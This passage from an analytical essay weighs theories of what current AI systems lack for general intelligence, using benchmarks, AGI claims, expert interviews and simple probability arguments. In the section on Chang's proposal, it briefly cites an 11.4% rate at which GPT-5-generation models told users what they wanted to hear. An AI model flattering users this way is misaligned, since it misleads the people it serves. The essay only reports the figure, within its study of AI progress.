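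The positive result needs the same caution, because it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Writing out the steps is also slow. A million steps at one token each would take Claude Opus 5 hours, while a short program would finish in well under a second, so running code is the better extension for long exact calculations.

Other designs gain sequential power but are harder to train in parallel. A recurrent network updates an internal state after every token, so it can follow the ball in a single reading, but for the same reason it is hard to train on many tokens at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, without proving it, that any network as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel training made very large models affordable, so a design that gives it up could lose more ability than it gains.

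Repeating the same layers many times is a compromise, and a network that does this has beaten a standard transformer trained on the same data. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) solved about 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples, while a standard transformer with several times as many weights solved none. However, the recursive model does more computing per answer and can solve only the kind of puzzle it was trained on. A large language model could also write a Sudoku solver in a few lines of code.

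### Keeping the network and adding a layer around it

Chang accepts LeCun's diagnosis that current models are "all forms of System 1", psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking, but draws the opposite conclusion. Chang argues that the language model is a store of patterns that any general intelligence would need, and that it lacks a layer on top to control how those patterns are used. The layer's four levels select the relevant patterns, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, record commitments and contradictions, and decide when to assert, revise or refuse.

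For the selection of patterns, Chang proposes a score,

S = ρ − d − γ log k,

where ρ is how strongly the context points to the intended rule, d is how unstable the model's answer is when the wording changes, k is the number of examples or other cues, and γ is the cost of adding more. The model follows whichever rule has the highest score, its old habit or the new one. Extra cues help at first and then hurt. If, say, ρ were 1 − 1/k and d stayed fixed, the score would peak at k = 1/γ, or ten examples for γ = 0.1.

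Some evidence is awkward for the theory. In one test, a few pictures of cats taught an image model to accept 96.4% of other animals and 9.1% of vehicles, so the examples had picked out something like "animal" rather than "cat". Chang's argument that longer reasoning does not help is also partly a matter of definition, because it classes everything a model learns in post-training as System 1, however deliberate the behaviour looks. The supporting figures, such as an 11.4% rate of telling users what they want to hear, come from the GPT-5 generation, which later models have replaced.

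ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses gives better support for the general idea. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra's score was more than half again as high with the harness that kept a better record of earlier reasoning, which is the third of Chang's levels. No architecture change has produced a gain that large in a like-for-like test on such a general model. But the harness did not include the debates and audits that Chang proposes, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping records than for the whole stack. It also suggests that the layer is more an engineering problem than a missing idea.

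Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue for many specialised agents instead of one large model, because a single model has to compromise between tasks. Suppose a model has one weight and two equally common tasks. The best value is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second, and errors on the second count nine times as much. The best compromise is 0.9, which fits neither task. Two specialists and a router that sends each question to the right one would avoid these errors.

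They also compare how much data each approach needs. In their bounds, halving the error multiplies the data needed by 2ᴰ for a single model, where D is the number of dimensions of the whole input, and by 2ᵈ for the specialists, where d is the largest number of dimensions that any one task depends on. If D = 100 and d = 10, the single model needs about 10³⁰ times as much data, and the specialists need about 1,000 times as much.

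These results depend mostly on their assumptions. The compromise hurts performance only if each task has a single best setting of the weights. Large networks have many best settings for each task, and in the two-weight example of catastrophic forgetting, one setting solved both tasks perfectly. The second calculation assumes that a single model cannot discover that its inputs fall into simpler groups. If language models had this limitation, no amount of text would have been enough to train them. The calculation also assumes that the router almost never makes a mistake, but identifying the kind of problem is often the hard part of a job.

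Today's agent teams also differ from the specialists in the theory, since they are mostly copies of one model. They offer speed and separate context windows. The thousand agents that built an operating system in eight days did 8,000 agent-days of work, which would take one agent nearly 22 years. A fair test would give a single agent the same total computing power and good notes, then compare the results on projects that divide neatly and projects that don't. If the team did better only on projects that divide neatly, that would be a reason to use more computers, but it wouldn't suggest that intelligence needs many agents.

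## The view that no single idea is missing

Better record-keeping improved GPT-6 Astra more than a new architecture has improved any comparably broad model. Such results can suggest that no single idea is missing, but people mean four different things by this. Some think known methods will reach general intelligence with more computing power and engineering. Others expect to need one or two breakthroughs as well. Executives of OpenAI and Nvidia say AGI already exists. Some researchers think the question is badly posed because intelligence is not a single quantity that a system could have too little of. These positions conflict. If AGI already exists, reaching it does not require more scale, and if intelligence is not a single quantity, AGI cannot arrive on a particular date.

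### More scale and engineering

The case for scale starts from effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates its growth from three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computing. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Three more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 1,000. Most of the algorithmic gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

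Advocates of scale also argue that no obstacle critics have named has withstood sustained effort by developers. Models went from failing Chollet's puzzles to solving over 90% of them, and their scores on the games without instructions rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Advocates conclude that developers will overcome the remaining obstacles too.

Catastrophic forgetting is a difficult case for this view. Researchers demonstrated it in 1989, and the leading products still have frozen weights. Advocates of scale can reply that laboratories never tried very hard to solve it, because notes and long context windows were good enough. That may be true, but if every remaining obstacle is counted as one that nobody has seriously attacked, no evidence could ever contradict the rule. Most of the obstacles that were overcome quickly could also be scored, so developers could tell at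 once whether a change had helped.

Progress also depends on how much ability extra compute adds. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to some measure of ability, progress is steady while effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about half as fast if that growth slows to threefold. Genewein and colleagues think ability could grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially, but that the current approach may equally reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

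### A breakthrough or two

Better algorithms, one of the three factors, are themselves ideas, so the middle group disagrees with the advocates of scale mainly about how big the remaining ideas are. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that current systems lack consistency, continual learning and long-term planning. According to Business Standard, he measures general intelligence by whether a system has all the cognitive abilities that people have, and thought it could be five to eight years away. He calls today's systems "jagged" because they can win gold medals at the mathematics olympiad and still get elementary sums wrong when the question is phrased a certain way.

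The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes inconsistent performance by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. The model attempted each biology problem five times. On problems that at least one human expert had solved, it usually got all five attempts right or none. It also solved about 30% of the problems that no expert had solved, but typically in only one or two of the five attempts.

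Such inconsistency would hardly matter with a reliable checker. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and the checker would identify the right answer. Without a checker, the user has no way to choose among the ten answers. This is one reason the same models can look very capable in mathematics and unreliable at office work.

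Hassabis's list gives the abilities that AI systems lack but not the reasons they lack them, so we can't tell from it how many breakthroughs are needed. The three abilities may not be separate. An agent that learned from its mistakes would become more consistent, and it would plan better as it found out which of its plans had failed.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. When a journalist asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman answered that AGI no longer had a role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

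Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by him. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that standard in September, and no AI has created such a company. Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

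Agüera y Arcas has a more careful argument for the same conclusion. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. Musser points out that this is not true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning in this way. He seems right that language models are broad, but a system can be this general and still do most jobs badly, so his claim is compatible with every gap on Hassabis's list.

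Markets have not reacted as if AGI had arrived. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise real interest rates by about one point. Long-term US government bond yields have instead fallen slightly on average around major model releases. This is evidence about what investors expect, and they could be wrong.

### Proofs, programs and experiments

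The achievements of 2026 are the best evidence both for scale and for the claim that AGI is here. One result that Genewein and colleagues list is a proof by OpenAI's AI that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many results in computer science had assumed this hypothesis. A computer checked every step of OpenAI's refutation. OpenAI also released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once, many in a form that a computer can check.

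The proofs are weaker evidence for the claim about Astra in particular. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model found the fluid-flow proof, and that Astra then helped formalise and verify it.

An engineer used AI to convert a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. METR tracks such progress with a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR (2026) found that the horizon grew exponentially through 2025, at about the historical rate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its revised test would take a person eight hours or more, so estimates of very long horizons are based on few examples.

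Critics often say that AI can solve a problem but not decide how to investigate one. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested part of this ability. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, and kept them private. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits. They were paid to study the field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments. The models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

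The multiplier compares how much chip time a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If a model takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the models' speed at reaching good results is improving faster than the quality of their final results.

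Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI submissions against the literature. Most tuned or combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none contained a newly invented component. The human submissions contained no inventions either: 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. The lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish the AI from the experts, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much. The experts did have one clear advantage, in that the best of them measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

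### Where the newest systems still fall short

Astra's scores vary widely between kinds of work. AGI Society lists 97.6% on extremely hard mathematics problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but few people who could solve the mathematics problems would struggle with the office tasks.

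Reliability also drops sharply on longer work. Huxiu reports that a leading system can work alone for 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only for 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. If the system made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour, its chance of success would shrink exponentially with time, and the 80% figure would be almost four hours, more than three times the reported one. So the system must also fail at some short tasks for reasons other than length, which is what Hassabis means by jaggedness.

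Outside benchmarks, small lapses of judgment add up. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in four months. GPT-5.6 moved Halperin's old playlists from one music service to another, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

Physical work is further behind. The robot that planned with V-JEPA 2 grasped a box in a quarter of its attempts, and Hassabis expected the significant breakthroughs in robotics to take another two or three years. The 2026 advances in writing proofs and programs did little to close this gap because that work requires no physical action.

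Success at solving problems also doesn't show that a system can choose them. Hassabis says that finding the right question is much harder than settling a conjecture, and TasteVal doesn't test this because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with these choices about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, at its highest effort setting, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Because even specialists agree only loosely on what is worth doing, this ability is hard to train and to measure.

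### Astra against the proposed tests

After the claims by Brockman and Huang, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Some of the older tests require a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. AGI Society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something its designers cannot account for. Nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. AGI Society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS, an Australian computing society, that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

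The most concrete proposal comes from a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed in December 2024 that a single AI able to do eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that autumn, bet that AI would do this by the end of 2027. Each task may use about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and none of the tasks is physical.

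| Task | Whose ability it matches | Can software check success? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, its plot twists and its jokes | Ordinary adult | No |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | No |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions | Ordinary adult | Partly |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Yes |
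| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases | Expert | Partly |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Partly |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | The very best | No |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | The very best | No |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries | The very best | Mainly in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best | Yes |

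In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see how Astra did (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). By his account, then, Astra had not yet tried any of them.

Public evidence now comes close to meeting the standard on several of the test's ten tasks. Astra mastered games it had never seen, AI systems have written or converted very large programs, and the computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a major discovery. Anthropic's newest model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. None of this formally meets the standard. The proof task, for example, requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. But software can check at least part of the result on these four tasks. It can't check four of the ten,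 so a system that passes the test must succeed on at least two tasks that only human judges can assess.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The criticism is fair, since almost no one could do eight of the ten. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, but a system could fail and still be as capable as an ordinary adult.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

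LeCun rejects the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people rarely notice the problems they cannot conceive of. If he is right, humans have no general ability that AI could lack.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides of this dispute realists and pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover how it works, and that it can be used to rank different systems. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to the setting it developed in, with no common scale. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has walked, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. Pluralists think it makes no sense to ask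 whether the ant navigates more intelligently than a bird that remembers landmarks.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the realist view a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ(π).

Here V_μ(π) is how well agent π achieves its goals in environment μ, and w_μ is the weight of that environment. Suppose one system scores 0.9 in mathematics and 0.3 in office work, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first system scores higher overall, 0.60 to 0.55. If office work gets 70% of the weight, the second scores higher, 0.57 to 0.48. Realists need a reason to prefer one set of weights, and pluralists think there is none.

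The two sides therefore read the same evidence differently. Realists see smooth improvement with scale as convergence on general intelligence, and they attribute failures to too little data or engineering. Pluralists see the same improvement as better performance on particular benchmarks, and failures as a mismatch between the system and the task. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism, which is that the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything if it applies to every strategy that works in its own setting.

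Pluralism is a good objection to announcing the date on which AGI arrived, but a weaker objection to asking what current systems lack, because we can ask that without using the word "intelligence". An employer can list the tasks in a job, see which ones an agent fails, and ask why. If the same cause explains most of the failures, one idea may still be missing, whether or not there is a single scale of intelligence.

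### Many small gaps, or one deep gap seen from outside

A list of weak spots in AI systems is compatible both with many small gaps and with one deep one. It is more informative to see how far repairs carry over to new kinds of work. Similarly, a man who misses appointments, loses his keys and tells the same story twice in an evening may have three bad habits or one failing memory. A diary will fix the appointments in either case, but if his memory is failing, he will have other lapses that a diary doesn't prevent.

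The evidence for this view is mixed. When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, its scores on the games rose at every effort setting, so one repair removed many failures. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, in which case Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 would be partly a patch for that kind of game.

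Many of the remaining failures also occur where the system gets no quick feedback on how well it is doing. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring rule on four of their problems, so that the model had to work out its own measure of success. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost half or more of their efficiency, although Opus 5.0 started out eight times as efficient. This looks like a single weakness that general improvement doesn't remove. But with only four problems, the drops could be due to chance, and the human experts never tried the problems with the rule hidden, so they might have lost as much.

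The same numbers also support the advocates of scale. With the rule hidden, the newer model was still more than nine times as efficient as the older one, so the weakness did not slow progress between them. If that continues, a deep weakness could remain while systems overtake people at the work it affects. It would matter most in work where extra speed and more attempts don't help, such as handling an offended client or choosing a research question that will take ten years to answer.

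## Testing the candidates against each other

An AI agent that offends a client might lack experience with clients, a lasting memory of this one, practical know-how, any contact with the things its words refer to, or a network suited to planning ahead. Because every candidate can explain the failure, it does not help us choose between them. A comparison has to start from cases where the candidates predict different things.

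### Four questions for each candidate

1. What failure does this candidate predict that its rivals do not?
2. Could a system be generally intelligent without it?
3. If developers closed this gap, which other gaps would close too?
4. Is it a separate gap, or another candidate under a different name?

The table gives a result that would favour each candidate over its rivals, and the rival that people most easily confuse it with.

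| Candidate gap | Result that would favour it | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | A copy that acted forecasts outcomes better than a copy that read an expert's log of the same length | Learning after training |
| Learning after training | Weight updates keep improving an agent at a job after better notes have stopped helping | Learning from experience |
| Grounded meaning | Given the same written instructions for a new device, models do far worse than people, and photographs remove most of the difference | Learning from experience |
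| Procedural knowledge | Models break rules that they have stated correctly much more often than people do | A different architecture |
| A different architecture | A failure survives more data, notes and tools but disappears with a new network at the same computing cost | Any of the others |
| No single missing idea | All the failures shrink as resources grow, and a repair in one area does little for the rest | One deep gap that developers have partly patched |

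Laboratories have run hardly any of these comparisons. Mancoridis and colleagues ran half of the procedural knowledge comparison. They measured how often models broke rules the models themselves had stated, but not how often people do the same. Searle's version of the grounding gap is not in the table because it predicts no failure.

Most of the evidence on what general intelligence can do without comes from people. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had normal scores on intelligence tests. If general intelligence means what those tests measure, a system might have it without continual learning. It could not under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because lasting storage is one of their ten abilities. Molaison could not have learned a new office job either. His case also helps to separate two candidates, because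 it shows that people, at least, can gain a practical skill without memory for events. Over several days of practice, he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2020), in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, proposed a method for finding which gaps, once closed, would help close others. Experts list the abilities that AI systems still need, then draw an arrow from ability A to ability B wherever progress on A would make progress on B more likely. The abilities with the most outgoing arrows are called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Two abilities stood out on their trial map. Symbol-like representations, meaning abstract and separable internal codes, had arrows to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Flexible memory, the ability to store,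 find and reuse knowledge, had arrows to continual learning and to planning with delayed rewards. A 2021 version of the work, *Artificial Canaries*, added the ability to reason about unobservable things, such as intentions.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map without the expert panel that their method calls for, and later results give it mixed support. The arrow from memory to planning looks right, because GPT-6 Astra did far better at unfamiliar games when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. But models mastered grammar and then mathematics while their memory stayed weak. Either they acquired symbol-like representations that did little for flexible memory, or they learned grammar and mathematics without such representations. Cremer and Whittlestone could answer that an arrow only makes progress more likely, which is a reasonable definition but makes any single arrow very hard to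 refute.

We can check whether two candidates are the same by looking for a system that has closed one gap but not the other. AlphaZero learned from experience by playing against itself, but its weights were fixed after training. A language model that its developers fine-tuned on the news every week would keep learning after release, but only by imitation. Learning from experience and learning after release are therefore separate gaps, even though Sutton wants one agent to close both. Grounding is harder to separate from experience. If "grounded" means that a system acts and sees the results, both candidates lead us to recommend the same training and expect the same failures. Architecture differs from the other candidates because a new network is a proposed remedy, which someone could favour for closing any of the other gaps.

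### How far one result should change an opinion

Suppose a sceptic thinks that current systems lack some idea, and that without it they have a 5% chance of passing a certain test next year. On the rival view, nothing is missing and the chance is 60%. An observer starts out thinking the sceptic three times as likely to be right, which is odds of 3 to 1 or a probability of 75%. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two chances:

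(3/1) × (0.05/0.60) = 1/4.

After a pass, the odds for the gap are 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. A failure multiplies the prior odds by 0.95/0.40, which raises them to about 7 to 1, or 88%. A pass changes the observer's opinion much more than a failure because it is more surprising. The observer should have given it only a 19% chance beforehand (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.60).

This works only if both sides state their figures in advance. A sceptic might see the pass, decide that the test was easier than it looked, and say that a system with the gap had always had a 40% chance of passing. The odds would then be 2 to 1 in favour of the gap, so the observer's confidence in it would fall only from 75% to 67%. The test may have been easy, but without a recorded figure it is hard to tell an honest correction from an excuse.

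A system can also pass because its developers trained it on something close to the test. Suppose the chance of this is 30%, and a system trained this way always passes. The chance of a pass is then 33.5% with the gap (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) and 72% without it (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60). After a pass, the odds are still about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the gap, a probability of 58%, compared with 20% if such training is ruled out. This is why private tests are worth the expense. ARC Prize expected AI systems to need substantially more exploration than people in its games, and Astra's success is strong evidence against that expectation partly because most of the games were private.

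Passing a second test of the same kind adds little evidence. Two independent passes would take the odds from 3 to 1 down to 1 to 48. But if both tests are puzzle games, a system that passes one will probably pass the other whichever view is right.

### Sharing the credit between two gaps

Even if several gaps are real, there may be no single answer to which is the main one. Suppose a system scores 40 on a test of office work. Adding lasting memory raises the score to 60, adding better judgment of its own work raises it to 55, and adding both raises it to 90.

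| Order in which developers add them | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B, then A | 35 | 15 |
| Average of the two orders | 27.5 | 22.5 |

This average is called the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the gains from cooperation. By this measure, A is the main gap. But a laboratory that added A first would see the larger improvement when it added B, and might well report that B had been the missing idea.

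A is worth 20 points alone and B is worth 15, but together they are worth 50, so the dispute is about how to credit the extra 15 points. The Shapley value splits them equally, which seems fair but is only a convention. Someone who gives all 15 to B would credit B with 30 points and A with 20.

The interaction can also be negative. In ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%. With the provider's adapter, they scored 99.9% and 100%. The new model added 7.6 points without the adapter and 0.1 with it. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the adapter adds about 33 points and the new model about 4. But no score can exceed 100%, so a test that a system has nearly mastered is a poor measure of how much a better model adds.

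Few developers publish all four scores such a calculation needs. For some candidates nobody could produce them, because a developer cannot add grounding or a new architecture without changing the rest of the system.

### What 25 experts named as missing in 2019 and 2020

Researchers have named missing ideas before, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the University of Oxford, compiled one of the fullest lists by interviewing 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, and published it in 2021. Cremer asked what prevented deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, from producing a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for paid work.

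Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments and did not try to count how many researchers held each view. The sample included eight machine learning researchers, seven computer scientists, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Within each field, Cremer looked for people who had given relevant talks, written on the subject, or worked for organisations that try to build or study human-level AI. Those who lived nearby or already knew the topic had priority, and most worked in or around London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. They ranged from doctoral students to professors, and 23 of the 25 were white men. (Several women declined to take part, but no men did.)

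The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer adapted the questions to each person's field, asking, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. The experts named 40 limitations, ranging from how easily small changes to an image fool a network to the lack of conscious experience. Cremer kept the experts' own terms, so some of the 40 may be the same problem under two names. Cremer also did all the interviewing and sorting alone, and someone else might have found different themes.

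All 25 thought that deep learning was useful. Optimists expected more data and computing power to bring most of the missing abilities, and some thought the field already had all its basic insights. Pessimists, who often drew on what they knew about animals, thought that essential insights were missing and that the easy successes might soon run out. Cremer then looked for issues that both groups used to support opposite conclusions, and found five:

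- **Abstraction:** do neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- **Generalisation:** is the way they handle new data a good reason for optimism?
- **Causal models:** is it necessary, and feasible, to build compact models that explain the environment using deep learning?
- **Planning:** will complex enough training environments produce long-term planning without further ideas?
- **Intervention:** does a system have to learn by acting in a complex real environment, and can deep learning support this?

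The question about intervention is close to Sutton's argument about experience, and the question about causal models is close to LeCun's argument about world models. The study lists continual learning among its 40 limitations but not its five disputes, perhaps because optimists and pessimists did not draw opposite conclusions from it. One early reader of the study was fairly confident that abstraction, generalisation and causal models would not be major problems, but much less sure about planning and intervention, because the data they require seemed hard to obtain. That forecast has held up well, since current agents are weakest where feedback is slow and scarce.

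### What became of ten of the limitations

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, had already listed ten challenges and warned that the field might be approaching its limits. The table pairs each of ten limitations from Cremer's interviews with the closest challenge on Marcus's list.

| Limitation from the interviews | Closest challenge from Marcus | State in late 2026 | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
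| Grammar | No natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Overcome | Scale |
| Common sense | Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Overcome for everyday questions | Scale |
| Reading comprehension | Struggles with open-ended inference | Mostly overcome | Scale and post-training |
| Mathematical reasoning | None of the ten | Overcome | Reinforcement learning on written reasoning, on top of scale |
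| Generalising across domains | Shallow, with limited transfer | Partly overcome | Scale, reinforcement learning and better record-keeping |
| Efficient learning | Hungry for data | Partly overcome | Scale, then better record-keeping |
| Causal reasoning | Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Partly overcome | Scale, and tools for running experiments |
| Estimating uncertainty | Answers that users cannot fully trust | Open | Modest gains from post-training |
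| Continual learning | Assumes a largely stable world | Open | Notes and long context windows as substitutes |
| Interpretability | Not transparent enough | Open | New methods that explain small parts of a model |

Marcus worried that language models treated a sentence as a string of words, even though clauses can sit inside other clauses. He cited a 2017 experiment in which networks failed "spectacularly" when they had to combine known parts in new ways. Transformers, which already existed when Cremer did the interviews, learned to handle nested clauses from more text. Linzen and Baroni (2021) point out that this ability comes from raw text and general features of the network, whereas many linguists had thought that a learner needs a built-in preference for rules based on tree structure. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) suggests that natural languages do not consist of neatly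 separable rules. If so, a model that breaks a strict rule may be behaving much as people do.

To illustrate common sense reasoning, Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He thought such questions called for entirely different tools alongside deep learning, and he knew of nobody who had tried to answer them with deep learning. Large language models answer them easily. GPT-4 already did well on general knowledge when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it, and it came out before developers were training models to reason at length.

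Reading comprehension took longer. Marcus described an experiment in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a made-up quarterback to a passage about the Super Bowl. Similar additions cut the average accuracy of 16 models from 75% to 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, but not GPT-4. However, some tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage, such as following a new film and its jokes, are harder than answering questions about a passage.

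Mathematics is the clearest case in which scale alone was not enough. GPT-5 got full marks where GPT-4 had got fewer than half, and between the two, developers had added reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Whether this was a new idea is debatable. Reinforcement learning is decades old and people have long written out their reasoning, but the combination was new for large language models, and it depended on pretraining. As with A and B in the office example, much of the gain therefore came from using scale and reinforcement learning together. Some researchers had expected deep learning systems to become capable of reasoning. Communications of the ACM reports on a panel at which LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, saw no reason why they could not.

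The record on generalising across domains is mixed. Marcus described a program that had learned the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers changed the height of its paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the same point with MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. Astra, however, succeeded at games it had never seen, which counters both examples. Marcus also set a harder standard, that learning one game should make a system better at the next, which ARC Prize's scores do not measure.

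To illustrate efficient learning, Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Given this definition, a person can immediately say whether a friend has a schmister, but deep learning at the time had no way to learn from a verbal definition. Large language models can now do this within their context window. Nobody designed this ability; it came from pretraining at scale. However, these models still cannot learn to drive in 50 hours.

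Marcus's example of confusing causes with correlations was that children's vocabulary grows along with their height, although being tall doesn't teach anyone words. A current model can explain this, but perhaps only because people have explained it in print. Models can now also run experiments to find out what causes what, which is better evidence that they can tell causes from correlations. They do this less well when nobody tells them how success will be measured. Opus 5.0 lost half its efficiency when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule. Cremer's experts had also named identifying the right measure of success for a complex task as a weakness.

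Of the three open limitations, estimating uncertainty seems the most serious for everyday work. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at recalling facts without inventing any. Marcus put more weight on this problem in a later Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, where one example is a system that claimed eating socks benefits the brain. Interpretability is also an open problem, but a system could be generally intelligent without it, since people are generally intelligent even though nobody can read most of what happens in their brains. Marcus was unsure how much it would matter in the long run. His remaining challenge, that deep learning is hard to engineer with, is partly out of date. Programmers build products on language models every day, but they still cannot guarantee how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

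AI systems have therefore entirely or mostly overcome four of the ten limitations and partly overcome three, while three remain open. A different ten would give different totals. For example, interviewees also named conscious perception, which has no agreed test.

### Hindsight and the remaining obstacles

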